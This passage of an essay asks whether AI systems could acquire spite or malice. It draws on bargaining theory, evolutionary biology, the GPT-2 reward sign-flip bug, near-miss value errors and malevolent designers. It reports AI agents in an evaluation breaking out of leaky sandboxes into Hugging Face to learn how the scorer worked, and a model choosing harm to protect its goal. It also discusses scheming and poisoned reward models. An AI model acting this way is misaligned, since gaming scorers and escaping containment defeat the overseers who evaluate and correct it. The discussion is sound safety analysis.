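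The findings apply to a single model, and Jaipersaud and Creager designed every conflict so that doing harm would save the model's goal. The findings still show that a machine can choose harm to protect a goal it received in a few lines of text, even though it never evolved a survival instinct. They are weaker evidence about malice, because the model never had the chance to hurt someone when it had nothing to gain.

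### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

LeCun sees no sign of rebellion in this. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He blames the "leaky" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and calls such incidents entirely preventable.

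LeCun and METR could both be right about the motive. If the agents wanted only to do well in the evaluation, they attacked Hugging Face as a means to that end and not out of hatred. But Pinker asked in 2015 why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards, and the attack suggests that an agent might want to get past a safeguard to reach something useful on the other side. Better sandboxes would help, as LeCun says, but the agents they blocked would still have a reason to leave.

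METR's conclusion is still an inference about motive, and agents' explanations of their own behaviour can be incomplete or wrong. An agent that enjoyed damaging companies might also have attacked Hugging Face if doing so helped its score, just as the two nephews in the poisoning example act alike until the uncle signs over his estate. To distinguish such an agent from one that cared only about its score, investigators would need to see what an agent does when it gains nothing from causing harm, or when causing harm slows its progress towards its other goals, as it does for the machine that waits until the town is asleep.

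## When does hatred serve a purpose?

Economists who study bargaining have argued that a person can benefit from being willing to harm himself in order to hurt others, because people treat him more carefully if they expect him to retaliate regardless of the consequences. If they are right, hatred can benefit a person by making him willing to retaliate, even if he never thinks about the benefit.

### Threats that are costly to carry out

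A threat is easy to believe when the person making it would want to carry it out anyway, as when a homeowner tells a burglar that she will call the police. Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), calls such threats boring and is more interested in threats that would hurt the person who carried them out. If a shopkeeper threatens to spend £5,000 suing a customer who owes him £50, the customer may guess that the shopkeeper won't sue, because the lawsuit would cost him far more than he could recover.

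The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in the shopkeeper's position can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. Schelling also observed that a man who threatens to stab himself unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

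A strong emotion can work like the missing steering wheel. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out of the room. A calm seller would probably accept a slightly disappointing price rather than lose the sale, so a buyer who knew this would offer less. The buyer can't count on a furious seller to accept that lower offer.

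The economist Robert Frank built a theory of emotion on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to the summary in Collins (2012), *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a person who has lost money to a cheat may calculate that punishing him isn't worth it, but anger makes the person punish him anyway. Pinker credits several others with reaching the theory independently, including Schelling and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose title *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* is a fair summary of it.

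Frank applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, in a passage quoted in a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books. Once a country has suffered a first strike, it is too late to deter anything, and retaliating would only make the destruction worse. An attacker who expected its victim to reason this way would not fear retaliation. The threat therefore works only if the attacker thinks the victim may take revenge even if it would do no good.

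Deterrence also requires the attacker to know about the threat. Pinker's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has buried a network of bombs that will destroy all human and animal life if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm them. An American officer sends a bomber before the Soviets have announced the network, so it deters nobody. Pinker thinks honour, the desire to avenge even small insults in public, serves to advertise a person's vengefulness. He notes that people value honour most where no police will protect them, as among remote herders and in street gangs.

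Pinker also doubts that machines would be aggressive, since they never evolved. But in his explanation of revenge, evolution only supplied the emotion. A machine that bargained with others could benefit from a reputation for revenge in the same way, if some other process made it vengeful.

### Splitting 100 units

The ultimatum game from economics makes the argument more exact. A proposer offers to split 100 units with a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that wants only units will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer that knows this will offer next to nothing.

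Now suppose that the responder is spiteful. Let x be its own share, y the proposer's share and s the strength of its spite, and let its utility be x − sy. Refusing gives it a utility of zero, so it accepts only if x − s(100 − x) is at least zero, which means that x must be at least 100s/(1 + s).

| Spite (s) | Smallest offer the responder accepts | Left for the proposer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
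| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |

If the proposer wants only units and knows that s is 0.5, it will offer 33.3 and keep 66.7, because the responder would reject a lower offer and leave it with nothing. The responder gets 33.3 units because of its spite, but it values this deal no more than no deal, since 33.3 − 0.5 × 66.7 is zero. The gain benefits anyone who values the units themselves, such as the responder's owner.

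If the proposer doesn't know about the spite, it may offer 10 units. An ordinary responder would accept. For the spiteful one, accepting has a utility of 10 − 0.5 × 90, or −35, so it refuses and ends up 10 units worse off because of its spite.

A proposer might also know how common spite is without being able to tell who is spiteful. Suppose that a fraction p of responders have an s of 0.5 and the rest are ordinary responders with no spite. If the proposer offers everyone 33.3, they all accept and it keeps 66.7. If it offers next to nothing, only the ordinary responders accept, and it keeps about 100(1 − p) on average. The larger offer is therefore better for the proposer when p is above one third, and every responder then gets 33.3, spiteful or not. When p is below one third, the ordinary responders get a little and the spiteful ones get nothing. So no responder in this example gains from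 its own undetectable spite, though an ordinary responder can gain from the spite of others.

Game theorists have reached a similar conclusion about evolution. Macé and colleagues cite models in which agents pursue their preferences, while selection acts on the material results. In those models, if nobody can observe an agent's preferences, selection doesn't favour caring about other agents' payoffs, whether kindly or spitefully.

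Too much spite can also be a disadvantage when others do know about it. A proposer that could earn 50 units elsewhere would not deal with a responder whose s was above 1, because it would get less than 50 from the deal. Two spiteful agents may be unable to agree. If each has an s of 1.5, each would rather destroy the 100 units than take less than 60. No split gives both 60, so they end up with nothing. In general, two agents with spite levels s and t can agree only when s × t is no more than 1.

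Macé and colleagues worry about spite in powerful AI systems partly because a spiteful agent has more reason to risk a fight instead of settling. It values its opponent's losses, so it minds a mutually destructive conflict less and gets more satisfaction from winning. Spite could also stop well-intentioned AI systems from forming the alliances they would need to deter dangerous ones.

### Real and pretended anger

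Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment that used a one-dollar online ultimatum game to test part of the commitment theory. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder sent a written demand and a short video. The responder was really an actress working for the researchers. She demanded either 50 or 70 per cent of the money, and her face in the video was either angry or neutral.

Proposers offered more on average if she looked angry when she demanded 70 per cent, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 per cent. Reed and DeScioli explain that people often refuse less than half even without threatening to, so the smaller demand was already believable. By the formula above, someone who really would refuse anything less than 50 per cent has an s of 1, whereas refusing anything less than 70 per cent requires an s of about 2.3. Anger seems to have made an implausible threat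 more believable. If it had simply frightened people into being generous, it should have raised their offers in both cases.

*Credible Threats (2025)* develops a similar theory, in which communicated threats affect behaviour by interacting with people's beliefs and emotions. In this theory, such threats can have large effects even where standard economic analysis predicts none.

But the actress wasn't angry, and her success raises a problem that Pinker recognises. A person who could convincingly pretend to be vengeful would deter others without the risks of taking revenge. Pretenders should then do better than people with real tempers, until they become so common that nobody believes an angry face any more.

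Pinker answers that real anger is hard to fake. It uses facial muscles that most people can't control at will, and it comes with flushing and trembling. He suggests, though he admits it is unproven, that natural selection may have tied emotions to the body's involuntary systems partly for this reason, just as the Soviets would have wanted to show everyone the wiring of their doomsday machine. Reed and DeScioli's result counts slightly against his view, because a trained actress produced an expression that strangers believed, at least in a short video with little money at stake.

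*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a different objection to Frank's theory, arguing that it relies on a version of "constrained maximization", an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier. A constrained maximizer keeps to a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy, even when it would gain by cheating. Critics have attacked the idea severely. An obvious difficulty is that an agent that wants only its own gain has no motive to keep to the policy once it would gain more by cheating.

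The spiteful responder in the bargaining example avoids this difficulty because, when the offer is too low, it most wants to refuse. It would have no reason to accept unless its final goal changed, so spite is a more dependable commitment than a resolution to be tough.

### Adopting a goal in order to be believed

Agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals from change, but Bostrom lists exceptions, including one he calls social signalling. An agent may miss out on a good deal because nobody trusts it to keep its word. If others can inspect its goals, it could make honouring its earlier commitments a new final goal and let them verify the change.

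A responder that wanted only units could do something similar by giving itself an s of 0.5 and showing the proposer the change. This would be a good decision by its original standards, since it would get 33.3 units instead of next to nothing. Afterwards, though, its spite would be a final goal. It would refuse an offer of 20 even if it never bargained again and nobody heard about the refusal.

The woman in the earlier example couldn't decide to hate her neighbour in return for a million pounds. A machine that could rewrite its own goals might more easily acquire the wish to harm him, although this would not necessarily give it a low opinion of him. It would also have to convince others that the change was real. An inspector might be able to read an explicit number like s in a program's code, but reading a goal from the millions of connections in a neural network would be much harder. A dishonest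 agent could also show the inspector a doctored copy.

Bostrom's example is a desire to keep commitments, which would often be more useful than spite. It makes promises and threats believable, and it lets an agent threaten only what a deal requires. An agent that could freely choose its new goal would therefore have little reason to choose hatred. People may have evolved a crude desire for revenge because it happened to work well enough, since evolution doesn't compare designs in advance.

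### Revenge without thought of deterrence

Even if revenge evolved because it deters people, avengers often don't seem to think about deterrence. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of revenge research by Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand, which found that people cite deterrence when asked to justify their revenge. But when people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. In economic games, they take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe from future harm than others do, which is hard to explain if they see revenge as protection.

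The results suggest that many people want revenge for its own sake. This doesn't refute the theory that revenge evolved as a deterrent. Hunger exists because it kept our ancestors alive, but a hungry person who wants a sandwich doesn't usually think about survival.

Experiments on animals show how hard it can be to identify the motive. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, also distinguish spite from punishment meant to change the target's behaviour. In one experiment they describe, chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food if the partner had stolen from them. In another, capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more food than they did, however the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But the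 chimpanzees might have wanted revenge, and the capuchins might have objected to having less food rather than wanting to harm anyone.

### Getting ahead by harming a rival

Spite can also be useful when nobody knows about it, if success depends on doing better than others. Suppose that two agents have 50 points each, and either can give up 1 point to remove 3 from the other. An agent that gives up 10 points ends up with 40 and leaves its rival with 20. If a trainer keeps whichever agent has more points, this is a good strategy even if the rival doesn't expect it. If both agents do it, they finish with 10 points each.

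The advantage of spite shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If an agent gives up 1 point to remove 3 from a single rival, its lead over the average of its n rivals changes by 3/n − 1 points. The lead grows by 2 points with one rival, stays the same with three, and falls by 0.7 with ten, because the nine rivals it left alone each gain 1 point on it. Spite could still help in a large group if only the winner survived and the agent could harm its closest competitor.

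Watson and colleagues used the same ratio in an online experiment with 346 people. Participants earned points in a game, then could spend up to 10 of them to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by up to 30. The partner was really a computer program. The researchers told most participants that earlier players had been either spiteful, neutral or generous. People tended to be generous, but less so after hearing about spite than after hearing about generosity.

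Earlier experiments had found more spite, but Watson and colleagues point out that many of them let people harm a partner for free or gave them no way to help one. The new result is still weak evidence about competition, because each participant's bonus depended only on their own points. With no prize for finishing ahead, people had no competitive reason to pay to harm a partner.

### Hamilton's rule and the rarity of evolved spite

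Biologists call a behaviour spiteful only if it reduces the lifetime fitness of both the animal that does it and the animal that suffers it. An animal that injures a competitor to get more food is selfish rather than spiteful, because it gains from the injury.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour a social behaviour when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness. For spite, C is positive and B is negative, so the rule can hold only if R is negative too.

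*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) explains negative relatedness by adding a third party. When one animal (the actor) harms another (the victim), others may benefit because they face less competition. Let Q₁ be the probability that the actor shares a gene with the victim, and Q₂ the probability that it shares one with those who benefit. The actor's relatedness to the victim is then (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂), which is negative if the actor is genetically more similar to the beneficiaries than to the victim.

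For example, if Q₁ is 0.1 and Q₂ is 0.5, relatedness to the victim is −0.8. If the actor gives up 3 surviving offspring to make the victim lose 5, Hamilton's rule gives −3 + (−0.8 × −5) = 1, so selection favours the behaviour. In effect, the actor gives up offspring to help its relatives by harming a stranger who competes with them. The actor therefore has to tell relatives from others. If it harmed animals at random, Q₁ would equal Q₂, relatedness would be zero, and the behaviour could spread only if the actor benefited directly.

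This requirement undermines some supposed examples of spite. Several biologists suggested that animals in small populations spitefully defend larger territories than they need in order to keep others out. Patel and colleagues re-examine a model of this behaviour in which the best territory size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a is the loss in offspring from each extra unit of territory. Halving the population would therefore double the best size. The behaviour is selfish because, as they show, the owner's offspring face less competition, and a larger share of this benefit returns to the owner when the population is small.

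Watson and colleagues call examples of spite in the strict sense "extraordinarily rare", both because harming outsiders is seldom the best way to help relatives and because researchers find it hard to rule out some later benefit to the actor. But costly harm may also arise in other ways. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) show that it can emerge in models where agents' behaviour and their network of partners change together.

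Hamilton's condition concerns the effects of a behaviour on fitness, not what the animal wants, so it doesn't show that real malice hardly ever evolves. If a man took revenge on a thief to make the thief suffer, and thieves then left his children's inheritance alone, a biologist could call his behaviour selfish even if he wanted the suffering for its own sake.

### How training could make a machine spiteful

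Macé and colleagues describe four ways machine learning could produce a spiteful final goal. One applies the commitment argument to training, where a spiteful agent may get better results because its opponents learn to give way. Games like chicken are especially likely to encourage spite, because the more likely one player is to hold firm, the less the other gains by holding firm too.

Spite could also lead directly to high scores. If a trainer keeps whichever agent does best, an agent that wants the others to fail will tend to do what wins. Third, a machine might pick up the goal by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Fourth, it might learn something useful in training and apply it too widely elsewhere.

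Macé and colleagues also explain how training could leave a machine far too vengeful without anyone noticing. Suppose a group of agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so none ever carries out the punishment. The trainer therefore can't discover that it is excessive, and training doesn't correct it. The first betrayal after training could then start a feud. Macé and colleagues add that a simple desire to punish might be easier for a machine to learn than working out which punishment would deter best.

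Their proposed remedies follow from these routes. Trainers could judge agents by their own scores rather than by whether they beat the others, or replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also reward agents for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it when it appears, and remove spiteful examples from the human behaviour that a machine imitates.

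Engineers may sometimes want a machine to punish cheats, so punishment alone doesn't prove spite. Macé and colleagues call for better tests and suggest asking why the machine punished someone. An agent that punished only to deter should have no reason to punish if it believed that no one, including the offender, would ever learn of the punishment. But the agent might not believe this, since tests often involve deception.

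Others might also exploit a less spiteful machine. In the bargaining example, the responder would get about 33 units less if s were reduced from 0.5 to zero and the proposer knew of the change. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know enough about the machine's preferences to adjust their behaviour or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect their remedies to matter most when engineers fail to give a machine the goals they intended. In that case, people would have less reason to mind if it got a bad deal.

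The risk that removing a machine's spite will expose it to exploitation probably depends on how the spite arose. If the machine became spiteful because opponents could see its spite and gave way to it, it could lose those concessions by changing. Removing spite would be safer in a machine that developed it by competing for the top score, since that machine may never have gained anything from being feared. Removal is safest when nobody can observe the spite, but in that case the commitment argument also gives little reason to expect spite to arise.

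Macé and colleagues are not confident that any of this would work. Even if trainers removed the pressure towards spite early on, the machine's goals might later change unpredictably. The case for intervening is that some of the remedies might require few resources, and that an agent that settled on less spiteful goals would have a reason to keep them.

### Final goals with a useful origin

Suppose a trainer runs thousands of contests between pairs of agents, keeps the winners and ends up with one that wants its rivals to lose. This goal is arbitrary in the sense that it serves no further end, but it exists because it helped earlier agents win. Asking whether the agent's spite is arbitrary or instrumentally rational therefore confuses the agent's reasons with the history of its goal. Pinker makes the same distinction about kindness. He thinks people feel real sympathy because it helped their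 ancestors, not because they hope to gain by it.

A goal that developed because it was useful can persist after it stops being useful. Pinker notes that people in modern states can't easily turn off their desire for vengeance, even where the police have made it unnecessary. Similarly, if the trainer stopped the contests and put the surviving agent to work in an office, the agent might keep trying to make its colleagues fail.

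The commitment argument explains vengefulness much better than it explains malice towards everyone. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the harm by giving in. AM's cruelty doesn't fit, because its captives can't make it stop. Macé and colleagues observe that few people have a general wish to make others much worse off regardless of how those others behave, which is roughly what the argument would predict. But in a zero-sum game, a player gains from an opponent's loss whatever the opponent does. Unconditional malice could therefore be useful throughout training to a machine that learned mainly from such games.

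## How could a machine come to hate by accident or by design?

Competition could make a machine spiteful, but a machine that never competes with anyone could still end up with a malicious goal, either by mistake or because somebody wanted it to have one. We can't infer much about how likely either of these is from the fact that such a goal is possible.

### Counting goals

One way to estimate the odds that a machine would come to hate by accident is to count possible goals. Of the many conceivable goals, most have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Suppose that each goal consists of wanting more or less of one thing, and that there are 1,000 things to choose from, including human welfare. Of the 2,000 possible goals, one is benevolent, one is malicious and 1,998 are indifferent. A goal picked at random would be the malicious one 0.05 per cent of the time.

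Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), makes a similar point about machines like AM. He calls a risk "hyperexistential" if it threatens something worse than a quick death for everyone, and gives Ellison's story as an example. A machine would have to aim at a small and very bad part of the range of possible outcomes to bring about such a future. Most simple goals would lead a powerful machine to rearrange the world and merely kill us in the process.

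But the odds depend on how we describe the goals. Suppose instead that every goal gives each of the 1,000 things a weight drawn at random from a range centred on zero. Almost no goal would then give human welfare a weight of exactly zero. About half would give it a negative weight and so be malicious, though usually only slightly and alongside 999 other interests. Bertrand's paradox is a similar problem in mathematics. If someone draws a line at random across a circle, the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on what "at random" means.

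*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a more practical reason for doubt. Belrose and Pope were arguing against the claim that AIs will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well in training while planning to pursue other goals later, but their main example applies here too. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. Networks trained like this learn to solve problems they have not seen. If training picked blindly among all the ways to get those 992 right, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, because an unimaginably large number of those ways get most of the other problems wrong.

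Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were often very similar to the good ones, but ordinary training still avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible goals is no evidence about which goals an AI will have. That seems too strong for cases where nobody understands how goals are chosen, since the count might then be the only evidence. But we know quite a lot about how engineers train AI.

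If their criticism is right and counting can't show that machines will scheme, then it can't show that they won't be malicious either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one case, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at getting them right. A system may also learn the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

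Neither error looks much like malice. The agent learned something that usually went along with collecting the coin, not to avoid coins. An agent that avoided coins would have scored badly from the start, so training would have changed it. In general, the exact opposite of the intended goal should be one of the hardest goals to acquire by mistake, unless the agent hides it or the scoring is wrong.

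### The cost of a minus sign

A very small mistake in scoring could give a machine a malicious goal. Let U be a rule that measures how well people fare. A complete version of U would be very long, because people care about health, friendship, privacy and much else. But a single misplaced minus sign would reverse it, and anyone who has U could add the sign on purpose. An agent that maximizes −U makes people fare as badly as it can.

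Suppose that U, the benevolent goal, takes 10,000 bits to write down and that reversing it takes three more. If each extra bit halves a goal's initial probability, as it does for the hypotheses that AIXI considers, then the malicious goal is one eighth as probable as the benevolent one. If a paperclip goal takes only 200 bits, it is 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as probable as U, so chance would almost never produce a machine whose goal was to help or harm people.

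But engineers who want a machine to care about people supply the 10,000 bits themselves, and after that only three bits separate the machine's goal from its opposite. By contrast, somebody trying to build a paperclip maximiser could make many mistakes but would be very unlikely to build a machine that tortures people.

This argument concerns the worst outcome by our standards. A cruder goal, such as causing as much physical pain as possible, doesn't require describing friendship or privacy and might be much shorter than U. Language models also learn a great deal about what hurts people from human writing, whatever goal their makers have in mind. Both points make a malicious goal easier to specify than the example suggests, but they don't make anyone more likely to specify one.

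### The GPT-2 sign error

A reversed sign has already affected a real but fairly harmless system. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write what people preferred. One task was to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores text as the labellers would. They then adjusted GPT-2 to write text that scored well.

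A model trained only to score well may drift into strange text that the reward model rates highly. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when GPT-2 moved too far from its original way of writing. GPT-2 was trained to maximize r − βD, where r is the reward, D measures the distance from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, while r stayed reversed. The invented figures below, with β at 0.5, show why that mattered.

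| Continuation | r | D | Intended score (r − 0.5D) | Whole score reversed (−r + 0.5D) | Only r reversed (−r − 0.5D) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

Reversing the whole score makes gibberish score best, whereas reversing only r favours fluent text that the labellers would hate. The researchers had told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else. The labellers rated the text correctly, but each low rating now taught the model to write more of what they disliked.

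The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line when they see a fault, could have prevented this.

The post calls the result "maximally bad output", but it was bad only by the standard the researchers had given the labellers. A writer who wanted to upset people could have written worse things than pornography. GPT-2 was not trying to upset anyone, because its score depended on the text and not on its effect on readers. A 2024 video script by someone using the name Writer and a co-author called Jai describes the model as "an evil AI hell-bent on making everything as horny as possible". The description is a joke, but it shows how easily people mistake the cause of a machine's behaviour for a motive.

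Preferences can also reverse without a typing error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a modern reward model on 1,000 examples from one subject area that favoured harmful answers reversed its preferences in seven other areas. The same examples had a less complete effect on the language model underlying the reward model. Fine-tuning on narrow preferences of any kind brought the reward model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only the harmful examples then moved the representations of harmful answers to the side that earns a positive score.

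The harmful examples were deliberate, and a reward model only scores answers, so this was not an accidental case of malice. But engineers use reward models to train other systems. If they used a reversed one without noticing, it could have much the same effect as the 2019 bug, even though the code would contain no misplaced minus sign.

### When an almost correct goal is worse

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, calls this sort of mistake a "near miss" in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A near miss is an attempt to give a machine human values that almost succeeds and has worse results than not trying. His everyday example is from the 2016 American presidential election, when an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to tell colleagues that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The typo helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's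 account. Either a correct reply or a meaningless one would have prevented this.

His simplest case for AI is a machine with a perfect description of human values but with the sign reversed. He admits this is a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could protect against a stray cosmic ray flipping the sign, and separate teams could check each other's work for human mistakes. In his slightly more realistic case, people ask a machine to fill the universe with happy minds, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds that suffer from depression or anxiety.

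The second machine is not malicious. In the earlier formula, P + wH, it has a positive w but a mistaken version of H. The reversed machine has the right H but a negative w. Tomasik expects the mistaken machine to cause far less suffering per mind because it isn't trying to cause any.

Tomasik also explains why even a tiny chance of reversal might matter. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. A machine that opposed suffering could at best remove that millionth, but if its goal were reversed, it could make suffering a million times as great. Giving the machine this goal would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop caring about suffering. The calculation treats the chance of a reversal as fixed, although careful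 engineers could reduce it.

The risk of a near miss may not fall steadily as research improves. There would be almost no such risk if nobody tried to give machines human values, and none if researchers succeeded completely. The risk is greatest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether further progress from here would raise or lower it.

Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. A machine with most of our values might at least avoid creating the worst kinds of agony. One that wanted only paperclips would have no such inhibition if simulating creatures in pain helped its calculations.

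### Keeping the worst goal out of reach

Yudkowsky thinks engineers should keep a machine's design as far as possible from any design that would cause something worse than death. He considers writing the machine's goal as V + W, where V represents human values and W is a decoy that ranks some harmless event, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the goal's sign flipped, the machine would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

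He thinks this would fail. The machine might realize that nobody would ever write the string unless the machine's goal had singled it out. It would then have a reason to remove W when it designed its successor, because doing so would make the terrible event less likely, and the successor would have V without the decoy.

His preferred solution is to leave out the information a reversed machine would need to aim for torture. An early, powerful machine could do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it would not have to know which side effects people dread most. If people labelled examples for it, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of such a machine's goal might still kill everyone, but it would not direct the machine towards torture.

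One drawback of this proposal is that a machine without a full account of human values can't promote them either. The proposal also dates from 2017, and it would be hard to apply to language models that have read thousands of descriptions of torture. Engineers could still try to keep that knowledge out of the machine's goal, but the machine would then have the knowledge and lack only the goal, which is less separation than Yudkowsky wanted.

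He gives another reason for leaving the information out. If a machine cares about V and might give in to threats, its enemies can threaten it most effectively with whatever V ranks lowest. A benevolent machine could therefore give its enemies a reason to prepare what it most wants to prevent.

### People who want a cruel machine

Engineers try to prevent accidental harm, but a malicious designer intends it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on people who score very highly on some or all of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which they define as taking pleasure in inflicting pain. They argue that such people often gain power, and they cite Albert Speer's recollection that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. Advanced technology might allow a sadistic ruler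 to cause more suffering than any earlier ruler could.

A ruler who enjoyed cruelty would probably prefer an obedient machine to a malicious one. The obedient machine would torture people because he told it to, much as agent A frustrated them for money, and would stop if he changed his mind. If he instead gave it his own desire to make people suffer as a final goal, he could no longer call it off and might become one of its victims.

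A vengeful person has less reason to hold back. Someone who expects to lose a war may want a machine that will keep punishing the winners after he dies, which requires the machine to have a goal of its own. The designer need not be a sadist. Macé and colleagues note that various belief systems have included extreme retribution, such as eternal torment for sinners. A designer who sincerely believed such retribution was just could build a machine that shared his values exactly, and it would endanger everyone he considered a sinner.

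Designers might also unintentionally pass on cruelty to a machine. Some methods of training AI rely on a person whose feedback shapes increasingly capable systems, and Althaus and Baumann think it extremely valuable to make sure this person isn't malevolent. They also worry that a system might pick up its makers' readiness to make threats. They want tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, because a clever sadist can lie on a questionnaire. Most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths who never get caught.

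Althaus and Baumann say the evidence is "fairly weak" that malevolent leaders increase broader risks such as war and extremism. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But the case for keeping sadists away from powerful AI doesn't depend much on this evidence, because a sadist who controlled a capable machine would be dangerous even if most of history's disasters had other causes.

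### A cause without a reason

The edited version of AM, which tortures people without any complaint against them, was hard to believe in partly because nothing explained its goal. A reversed sign in its code would fully explain that goal. An engineer could identify the faulty line and when the mistake happened, and the machine would still have no grievance, no rival and nothing to gain.

The mistake would cause the machine's goal, but it would not be the machine's reason for having that goal. Unlike Othello, who had his belief about Desdemona in mind when he acted, the machine would not have the minus sign in mind. It might never learn about the error, and if it did, it could treat the discovery as a fact about its history and go on hurting people.

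A designer's reasons don't automatically become the machine's either. Suppose a widower blames a hospital's doctors for his wife's death and builds a machine whose final goal is to make them suffer. He hates the doctors, but the machine only has the goal of making them suffer. If an inquiry cleared them, he might regret what he had done, but the machine would have no belief about his wife's death to revise.

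The widower could instead give the machine his beliefs about the doctors and make its hostility depend on them. The word "hatred" would then apply to the machine too, and the inquiry's findings might stop it.

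## Would greater intelligence remove hatred?

A more intelligent version of the widower's machine could examine the evidence itself instead of waiting for an inquiry to clear the doctors. It could also consider where its hostility came from and whether it was worth keeping. Several critics of the orthogonality thesis think a sufficiently intelligent agent would do this and give up a goal like AM's, though they disagree about what would change its mind.

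### Knowing that cruelty is wrong

Suppose cruelty is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, just as seven is prime. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and it would be odd if it could master every other difficult subject yet miss that torture is wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a similar worry about the paperclip maximiser, which in the usual story learns human moral philosophy thoroughly in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but doesn't think anyone should take it for granted.

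Moral truths alone would not be enough to make a machine kind. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) lists three claims that must all be true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligence that began by hating people would stop, unless hating them turned out to be morally right.

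Philosophers disagree about these claims. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the subject. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, but only about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that knowing such truths moves people to act. At least 24 per cent therefore favoured realism without favouring internalism.

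Dung also thinks that internalism, even if true, offers less protection than it seems to. A professor might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and give her friends good moral advice, yet not care about any of it. A strict internalist has to say that she doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to report what other people think, as an atheist might use "sacred". But this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't imply that more study would make her kind. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would likewise conclude that it was insincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

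Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither.

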